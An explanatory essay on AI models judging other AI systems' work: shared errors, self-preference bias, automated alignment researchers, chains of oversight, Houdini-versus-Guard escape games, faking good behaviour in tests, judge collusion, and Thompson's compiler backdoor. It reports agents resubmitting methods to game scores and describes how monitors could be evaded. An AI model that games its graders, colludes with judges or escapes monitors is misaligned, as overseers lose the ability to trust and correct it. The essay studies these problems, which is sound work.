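People who cannot score an AI system's work, or who have more of it than they can read, often ask another AI system to judge it. For example, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. A physician who spent ten minutes on each of the 4,960 answers would need more than 800 hours. AI judges can also cost much less than human ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two AI models score 2,000 answers for about $78, and estimated that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. When the work is too difficult for the available reviewers, more time and money may not help, but a capable model may still be able to follow the work.

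### Graders, critics and automated researchers

AI judges come in three main forms:

| Judge | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | a question and one or more answers, often with a list of criteria | a score, a ranking, or a verdict of right or wrong |
| Critic | a question and an answer | comments on particular passages, which a person then checks |
| Automated researcher | another AI model and a question or goal concerning its behaviour | experimental results and a written report, sometimes with a retrained model |

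An AI critic can be useful even if nobody trusts it, as long as people can check the flaws it reports. If it reports that a payroll program crashes on 29 February, someone can run the program with that date and see. If an AI grader instead gives the program 6 out of 10, the score doesn't identify a specific problem to test, so people have reason to trust it only as far as the grader has been accurate on similar programs.

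OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) was an early test of AI critics. Human contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written, so they knew what a good critique should mention. They then compared critiques of the altered programs, noting whether each was thorough, invented bugs, or made trivial complaints. The AI critics caught more bugs than human reviewers but also invented more. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. Later models have found much rarer flaws. In 2026, for example, AI testing found soundness bugs in Lean, which Lean's developers could confirm and fix.

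But if a critic finds nothing, it matters how many errors it tends to miss, and whether a second judge would catch them.

### What a second opinion adds

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both judges miss only 1% of errors. If they tend to miss the same errors, the figure is higher. The correlation r measures this tendency. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the judges always miss the same errors. If p is the share of errors that each judge misses, then

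r = (share both miss − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The top line is how much more often the judges miss an error together than independent judges would, and the bottom line is the largest this excess can be. Rearranging gives

share both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 10% and r = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second judge catches 45% of the errors that the first one missed, whereas an independent judge would catch 90%.

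Correlation between judges' misses reduces the benefit of adding a second judge even more when the judges are very good. If each misses one error in 1,000, two independent judges together miss one in a million. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they together miss about one in 2,000.

Suppose developers train a system on whatever the first judge accepts, until every remaining error is one that this judge misses. By the same arithmetic, a second judge that normally misses 10% of errors will then miss about 55%, if the remaining errors are typical of those the first judge misses. The second judge may do better if training has exploited a quirk of the first, but this advantage will fade if the developers also train on the second judge's approval.

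### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers relied on independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

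In one experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently, and eight failed together on two inputs.

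Some students had made the same mistakes. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result in borderline cases because computer arithmetic has limited precision. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so having different teachers and classmates had not prevented these faults.

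On average, each program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. The published counts imply that two programs picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs, compared with fewer than one if their failures had been independent. By the formula above, that is a correlation of only about 0.02, but even a slight correlation can matter a great deal when failures are rare. A second program was still well worth having, since 13 failures are far fewer than 700.

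Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

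### Shared errors among language models

Language models share far more of their errors than those students did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

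Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They compared 130 models, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain much of the trend, and they leave the cause open.

Newer models fit the trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several groups of models judge which of two answers was better, on 400 pairs where the right choice was known:

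| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| The five small models, the three above and the three Gemini models | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |

The judges in the third row come from three different companies, yet they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, when one of them is wrong, another is wrong too about 60% of the time. Adding weaker models to the three strong ones made the group's errors more independent but its majority vote less accurate. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did best.

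Correlated errors reduce the effective number of judges, which statisticians sometimes calculate as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

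Kohli counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. People disagree on many of the questions, so some of the models' "errors" were probably reasonable readings. The models' majority vote was barely more accurate than the best single model (72.0% compared with 71.8%), and it was less accurate on two other sets of questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. On average, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. Someone who has to take the models' verdicts on trust cannot tell when a lone dissenter is right, but a lawyer who can look up the statute it cites can get much more out of the same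 models. So when people can confirm what the models report, they should follow up every objection, even if only one model raises it.

Shared errors also distort grades. In Kim's study, a judge compared other models' answers with the answer it would have given. It accepted wrong answers whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated weaker models. It also rejected right answers to questions it got wrong, so it underrated models better than itself. Such a judge is least useful for evaluating systems that can do things it cannot, which are the systems people most need help evaluating.

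### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge may also favour its own answers or those of similar models. This bias is hard to measure because the preferred answers may actually be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses.

Ansari and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing the ranks that different judges gave to the same answer. Each of their eight models ranked all eight answers to every medical question, without labels showing which model had written which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it. All eight models did this, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Adding the labels made the effect slightly smaller.

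Such a preference can arise from gaps in a model's knowledge. A model with no information about a dangerous drug interaction will leave it out of its answer, and won't mark the answer down for the omission when ranking it. Self-preference is then the extreme case of correlated errors. Goel and colleagues' results support this explanation, because their judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled the judges' own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model, for instance, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

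Studies differ on how strongly AI judges favour their own answers. Yang and colleagues measured how often a judge picked its own answer over one that two other AI models had scored almost equally. Among the 20 models studied, more capable ones were not reliably fairer, and several of the leading models strongly favoured their own answers. Asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by about a third. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, used three leading models as graders and found no strong sign that they favoured their own model families. The size of the bias evidently depends on the task and the model, so anyone using a grader needs to measure it for that use.

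### Automated alignment researchers

An automated researcher can do more than read another model's answers, because it can run experiments on the model and try to change it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault for up to two days, repeating these steps:

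1. An agent reads a description of the fault and the model's scores on three to five tests of it, but never sees the test questions.
2. It proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper, before it has any results.
3. A Claude monitor reads the code and rejects forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data. Another monitor checks that the code matches the paper.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes.
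5. A separate program scores the trained model and disqualifies it if its general abilities have become significantly worse.

For each of the ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents did not know about. This is the study's best evidence, because the agents could not search for methods that happened to pass that test. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while methods from six human researchers closed 20%.

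The comparison with humans is less informative than it looks, and Chen and colleagues give two reasons for not treating it as direct. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours for each idea but could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method for a given fault was selected from about 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised its score.

In an earlier version of the study, Anthropic wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a method worked. The later paper rightly drops this phrase, since some of the tests use AI models to grade free-form answers. AI models also checked the agents for cheating. They caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score, but may have missed other cases. Claude Opus 4.8 approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so it could have accepted a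 shortcut that the agents also judged legitimate. The hidden test gives better protection, because the operating system kept the agents from accessing its data.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been choosing its methods by their scores on the same kind of audit, so this result is weaker evidence than the results on the hidden tests.

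In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far AI had automated its research and development. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company notes that its own models made the ratings. Deciding who led a piece of work takes judgment, so outsiders have to take the figure largely on trust.

### How different the judges need to be

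Judges and the systems they judge might also cooperate, for instance by letting each other's errors pass. Using a judge from another developer, with different training, should make this less likely because the two systems are less likely to share aims or respond to a situation in the same way. But two quite different systems could still both gain from cooperating, and they might do so when it mattered even if their errors on ordinary questions had little correlation.

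Choosing a judge from a different developer also does little to reduce shared mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 among Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but a small model may be unable to follow the work it is judging.

Checking an AI system's work with something other than a language model can help with both collusion and shared gaps in knowledge. A proof checker cannot collude with the system whose proof it checks, and its bugs are largely unrelated to the gaps in a language model's knowledge. The same is true of a test that compares a program's output with known results. People who confirm a critic's finding for themselves don't need the critic to be independent or even honest. But no such method exists for judging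 questions such as whether a pension plan is fair, and a second language model may be the only other judge available.

People can also check a sample of the verdicts themselves. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find out how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. This requires answers that humans can score. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the system it judges, no statistical correction can more than halve the number of human-scored answers needed to measure the system's accuracy.

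## Where a chain of trusted systems can end

Suppose a pensions ministry wants an AI system, C, to review plans that its own experts cannot judge. The developers trust C because an earlier system, B, tested it and found nothing wrong. They trust B because a still earlier system, A, tested it. In a chain of trust like this, people trust each system because an earlier one tested it, but the developers still need a reason to trust A.

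Philosophers call this the regress of justification and have given three classical answers. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs. For AI, this means starting the chain with something people can check without another AI system, such as a multiplication or a sample of A's verdicts that experts have scored. If that first check is poor, later links won't make up for it unless they bring in new evidence.

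Coherentists hold that beliefs can support each other, like the crossing words in a crossword. A, B and C could each test the other two. Their agreement would be good evidence if an error in one of them would probably have led to disagreement. But language models share many of their errors, so three related systems may agree on a mistake.

Infinitists accept that every reason needs a further reason, without end. Nobody can build an endless series of AI systems, but developers could run another test whenever someone raises a new doubt. This approach suits researchers with plenty of time better than an official who has to approve a plan this week.

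The philosopher Olsson explains that reliabilists avoid the regress because they do not assume that knowledge requires justified belief. However, developers still need a way to find out whether A is reliable.

### Systems that score themselves

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the reading was correct. After months of this, she decides that the gauge is reliable. But she has never looked in the tank, and she would have reached the same conclusion if the gauge had been stuck on "full".

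Stewart Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. In his example, someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and then infers that it isn't a white table under a red light. But a white table under a red light would have looked the same, so looking at the table couldn't rule that out.

A developer who lets an AI system mark its own answers makes Roxanne's mistake. Suppose system A is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions and marks an answer as correct whenever it matches A's own. A will give 100% to itself and to any exact copy of itself. If a successor is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of A's, the two will agree on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the questions, so A will give the successor 58%. Developers who chose each successor this way would reject the better system and keep A's mistakes.

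William Alston thought that a similar circle affects all human knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he argued that nobody can show that a basic source of belief, such as perception or memory, is reliable without at some point relying on that source. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* describes the usual attempt, in which a person lists many things their senses indicated, notes that these were true, and concludes that their senses are generally accurate. But they know these things were true only because of their senses.

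Alston believed that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that this view has more serious drawbacks than even he thought, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no completely satisfactory solution to the problem of circularity.

This circularity is less of a problem for AI systems than for human senses, because people can often check an AI system by other means. Roxanne, for example, could check her fuel gauge with a dipstick. Such checks still depend on people's own eyes and reasoning, but so does everything else they believe, so this is no special reason to distrust AI. The circularity becomes a practical problem when the only available check on a system is another system that may share its faults.

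Alston also counted a source as reliable if it gives mostly true beliefs in the situations people normally encounter, setting aside contrived ones. This standard is reasonable for eyesight but riskier for AI systems, because training or search can select for the unusual cases in which a check fails.

### How errors add up

Even if A deserves trust, each new link can fail. If each link has a 98% chance of holding, the chance that ten links all hold is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. For fifty links, it is about 36%. For ten links to have a 99% chance of all holding, each must hold about 99.9% of the time.

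These figures assume that links fail independently and nobody corrects the failures. If one shared weakness causes all the failures, they tend to happen together, and the probability that all ten links hold can be as high as 98%. But systems with a shared weakness are less likely to catch each other's faults.

Correcting faulty links can make a chain much more reliable. If a separate test catches 90% of faulty links before anyone relies on them, each link's failure rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and a chain of ten holds with probability 98%. The test will catch a smaller share if developers keep retraining each successor until it passes.

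Later links may also be weaker than earlier ones, because the systems become harder to test as they become more capable. Suppose the first link has a 0.1% chance of failing and that chance doubles at each link, reaching 51.2% at the tenth. The chance that the first five links all hold is 97%, but the chance that all ten hold is only 28%. Developers who had seen five successes in a row would have had little warning of a later failure.

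### Games between overseers and stronger models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how well such a chain would work. They studied nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to escape oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it.

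They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a 400-point lead gives a 91% chance of winning. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as rated from people's preferences between chatbot answers. They assumed that a model's skill at a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line and levels off.

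The last column of the table gives their estimates for overseeing a model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps:

| Game | Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | five villagers identify a secret killer among them | helps both sides, but the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | a judge picks the correct side | helps the judge, but hardly the debaters | 51.7% |
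| Backdoor Code | find hidden behaviour in a program | helps both sides, but the attacker more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | helps the monitor, but hardly the AI system | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

Whether more steps help depends on who would win between equally capable players. Suppose the Guard would then have a 600-point lead, each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and the target is 1,000 points more capable than the first Guard. The formula gives:

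| Steps | Guard's lead in each game | Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 400 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 500 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 550 | 96% | 44% |

If the chain has too few steps, each Guard faces a much stronger opponent, but if it has too many, the small risks at each step add up. If the Houdini has the advantage when the two are equally able, the Guard is more likely to lose than win even the easiest games, and a single step is best.

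In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps grew with the gap in ability. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step for larger gaps, because attackers gained more from greater ability than defenders did.

Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and their estimates for longer chains assume that the steps are independent. The models were also playing assigned roles, and many of their backdoors would have been obvious to a human. More capable models wrote more working backdoors but did not hide them better. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well oversight of current systems would work. The method is more useful, because developers could use it to measure how quickly each side improves at a realistic task before deciding how many steps to use.

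They also note that developers may need to repeat the whole process. If each repetition has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that none has failed drops to half after 69 repetitions.

### Amplification

Some proposals keep a person involved in every link. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe iterated amplification, which trains a system with help from its earlier versions:

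1. A person receives a hard question and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current system answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The system learns to give such combined answers directly.
5. The person repeats the process with the improved system and harder questions.

The system begins by answering at random, so nobody has to trust it at the start. The chain begins with the person's ability to divide up questions and combine the answers.

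In one of their experiments, a table sent each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the system had to say where a number would end up after as many as 64 moves. One way to break up the question is to halve the number of moves. A system that can look up one move can answer a question about two moves by looking up the first and then the second. Once it has learned to answer such questions directly, it can help answer questions about four moves, then eight, reaching 64 after six doublings.

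The method learned this task and four similar ones almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a program took the person's place, and every task had an exact answer. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can break up real problems this way.

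Errors could accumulate here too. If the system gets each move right 99.9% of the time and copies every mistake, an answer about 64 moves will be right about 94% of the time. A mistaken answer to a vaguer question, such as which risks in a building's design matter most, would be much harder to notice.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which, as an added safeguard, the person also uses the current model to help inspect the model being trained. This could expose harmful behaviour that the person would have missed alone, but a flaw that both the person and the current model miss can pass to the next model.

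### Handing safety work to AI systems

A longer chain might eventually need no people. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (Clymer, 2025) asks when developers could let AI systems take over most safety research, including building their own successors. Clymer requires this handover to be safer than leaving human researchers in charge, but not perfectly safe.

He gives two conditions. The AI systems must be more capable than the people they replace in every skill the work requires. They must also be more trustworthy, meaning they are about as safe as they appear in tests and will stay that way until the work is done. Developers could test the first condition by removing recent safety research from a system's training data and seeing whether the system can rediscover it.

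Clymer expects the second condition to be harder to verify and offers four arguments that developers could combine:

- The systems are not faking good behaviour to pass tests, so they will probably behave similarly in the real work and try to keep their successors safe.
- Automated controls prevent serious harm even if some systems are untrustworthy, for instance because several would have to misbehave at about the same time to escape notice.
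- AI systems working under human supervision have already studied the decision so thoroughly that more human research would hardly change it.
- The systems have incentives to behave well, such as rewards for exposing misconduct by other systems.

The first argument depends on each generation correcting its own faults. Clymer compares safety to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push. Suppose each handover introduces one new fault on average, and the systems then repair half of their faults. The average after repairs never exceeds one fault, however long the chain. Without repairs, the average would reach ten faults after ten handovers.

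But some faults make a system worse at finding faults of the same kind. For example, a system that wrongly believes a monitoring method works may use that method to approve its successor. Clymer doesn't know whether the comparison with the bowl holds in practice, but he thinks capable AI systems could investigate it as well as people could.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected that people cannot tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones, so a system trained on their judgments will learn to tell them what they find convincing. Clymer agreed that this kind of training would fail and suggested small steps instead. A system that faithfully imitates an excellent researcher working for three months could help build one that imitates six months of work, which could help build one that imitates twelve. After seven doublings, the system would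 imitate 32 years of work.

Yudkowsky compared a chain of trusted systems to a series of people, each slightly cleverer than the last, controlling one another until the least intelligent are supposedly in charge of a government. Clymer replied that the people at the start would have to trust the later systems rather than control them, and that their main job would be to make sure the first systems weren't faking good behaviour.

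Another commenter asked what developers should do if they detect such faking, since training against the signs may only teach the system to hide them. Someone else suggested rejecting that model and training a new one differently, which reduces the pressure on the detection method but doesn't remove it.

Other commenters doubted that many short pieces of work can replace one long one. Some calculations take many steps in sequence, so extra workers don't speed them up, and a researcher who takes over after three months may not learn everything the previous one understood. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole. For example, ten clerks could each answer a harmless question about a bank, and someone could combine their answers into a plan to rob it. These objections apply to amplification too. Clymer conceded that his proposal was probably far from the best and said he used it because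 it was simple to discuss.

He expects developers to train the first such systems mainly on tasks with known answers. The developers would then need evidence that good performance carries over to safety research that nobody can score.

A system's good behaviour may also fail to carry over to new tasks even if the system never deceived anyone. One commenter imagined a kind, well-behaved musician who takes charge of a country's economy and makes terrible decisions. The musician wasn't pretending to be nice, but the new job requires different skills. Clymer answered that developers would have to test for expert skill separately. They can do this for programming, but testing judgment about problems nobody has faced before is much harder.

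The AI safety organisation Redwood Research takes up this difficulty in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post that mostly sets deception aside and focuses on what else the systems would need. They would have to do good work on vague, difficult problems even when nobody could check the results. If they could also improve their successors' judgment and alignment, they would be in what the post calls a "Basin of Good Deference", which is much like Clymer's bowl.

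The post's author is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but much less sure how easy it is to reach. The author guesses that, with a good start and about a month's lead over competitors, the AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, though nobody has measured this. The author warns that a rushed handover would be very dangerous, and recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. Developers could also defer to AI systems on some tasks while people kept doing others.

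*Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, then using the results to help automate the rest. The 2026 experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was a step of this kind. People could audit the trained model, but one step that they could score is weak evidence about later steps that nobody can score.

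### Compilers that pass on hidden changes

Programmers have studied one kind of chain in much more exact terms. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into machine code that a computer can run. Compilers are programs too, so programmers usually build each new version with an older one. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, showed how an attacker could exploit this:

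1. Change the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the login program.
2. Change it further so that, whenever it translates the source code of the compiler itself, it adds both changes to the result.
3. Build this compiler, then delete both changes from its source code.

The clean source code now produces a compromised compiler every time. Someone could read every line of source code for the compiler and the login program without finding the secret password, because it exists only in the machine code.

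David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect this attack, called diverse double-compiling. It requires a second compiler from a different origin:

1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler, X.
2. Use X to translate the same source code again. The result is Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

X's machine code may be quite different from the suspect compiler's, because the second compiler translates in its own way. But if the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it and X were compiled from the same source code, so they should produce identical machine code when they translate the same program. Y should therefore match the suspect compiler exactly. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's changes, Y will lack them and the two will differ. Wheeler showed that the method works on GCC, a widely used compiler.

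The second compiler can have faults of its own, as long as it doesn't make the same hidden changes. The method also requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same program, and computers that run the test correctly. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so if an attacker put the secret password in the source code, someone still has to find it there.

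A proof checker's trusted base includes the compiler that built the checker, and Wheeler's test can strengthen that base. The test doesn't work on a trained network, because no readable source code determines exactly what the network should do. Two training runs usually give different weights, and nobody could tell a harmful difference from the many harmless ones.

Reading the training data may not be enough either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these sequences also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. The preference generally did not carry over when the two models came from different base models. Using models with different origins therefore seems to help here too, but it doesn't allow an exact comparison like Wheeler's.

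### Löb's theorem

A chain of systems that rely only on formal proof faces another obstacle. Suppose system A acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is building a successor, B, that reasons by the same rules. A could check each of B's proofs, but before letting B act unsupervised, A must prove that whatever B proves is true. Because both use the same rules, A would have to prove that whatever A itself proves is true.

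Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that rules this out. It applies to any formal system that can prove basic facts about arithmetic and its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. For example, a system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" could also prove the false statement 0 = 1. A consistent system cannot prove 0 = 1, so it cannot prove that all its provable statements are true.

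Löb's proof uses a sentence, L, that means "if L is provable, then P". Suppose the system can prove "if P is provable, then P":

1. The system can reason that if L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P". It can also reason that if L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable. Together, these make P provable. So if L is provable, P is provable.
2. By the starting assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
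3. That is exactly what L means, so the system has proved L.
4. The system can confirm that it has proved L. By step 2, it has also proved P.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) describes what this means for AI systems that build successors. A could give B a weaker set of rules and prove them sound. But B would then have to give C still weaker rules, and so on, so each system could prove less than the one before. People could instead add an assumption that the shared rules are sound. This stops the decline, but the chain then depends on an assumption that A hasn't proved.

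The same limit applies to proof checkers. Lean's full logic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The soundness proof of con-leche, the verified checker for Lean, must therefore either assume something beyond Lean's logic or apply to a checker that accepts less than Lean does.

The theorem mainly affects attempts to build a chain in which every system proves its successor trustworthy in general. Such attempts face other difficulties first, because nobody can currently prove anything so general about a large trained network. The theorem gives no reason to think that B will make mistakes. People can still trust B because of its track record, and A can still check B's proofs one at a time.

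### A program that an accurate system cannot judge

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved a related result, which they presented in 2026 at FORC, a conference on responsible computing. They show that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- It is accurate, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know".
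- People trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level, meaning that it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human can prove the answer.

In the simplest version of their argument, an AI system, A, has to say whether a computer program always stops. A itself always finishes its work and gives the same answer each time. Panigrahy and Sharan then construct a program that contains a copy of A and follows these instructions:

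1. Ask A whether this program always stops.
2. If A answers "yes", run forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, stop.

If A answers "yes", the program runs forever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore never answers "yes", so the program always stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this short proof, but A can never give the right answer.

The same method works for other tasks, such as deciding whether a program ever does something that its designers have defined as harmful. The problem remains even with a time limit. For any limit, people who trust A can easily prove that a certain program won't stop within that many steps, but A must answer "don't know" about that program unless A itself runs for nearly that long.

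Developers could build a successor that recognises this program and answers correctly, but someone could write a similar program about the successor. Each system in a chain could cover the previous one's blind spot and still have one of its own.

The result does not show that human reasoning is superior. Suppose someone asks Alice, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" She cannot correctly answer "yes" or "no", but a friend who sees her stay silent knows that the right answer is "no". Panigrahy and Sharan likewise say they are not arguing that humans are strictly better than AI.

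Weaker definitions can avoid the conflict. Suppose people trust A only to be right on 99.99% of the programs they normally ask about. A could wrongly answer "yes" for the special program without breaking that trust. People could no longer prove that the program stops, because their proof depended on A never making a mistake. A's failure on this program would therefore not show that it falls short of human-level reasoning.

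People could also require human-level reasoning only on the problems they need to solve. A perfectly accurate system could still meet this requirement if it output "don't know" only for programs that nobody needed it to judge.

Not every weaker definition is enough. Panigrahy and Sharan also considered systems that estimate how likely a program is to stop, and allowed each estimate to be wrong by up to 25 percentage points. For any such system that always finishes, there is still a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time, yet the system must always answer "don't know" about it. This is because the relaxed standard applies to every possible program, including ones built to depend on the system's own answer.
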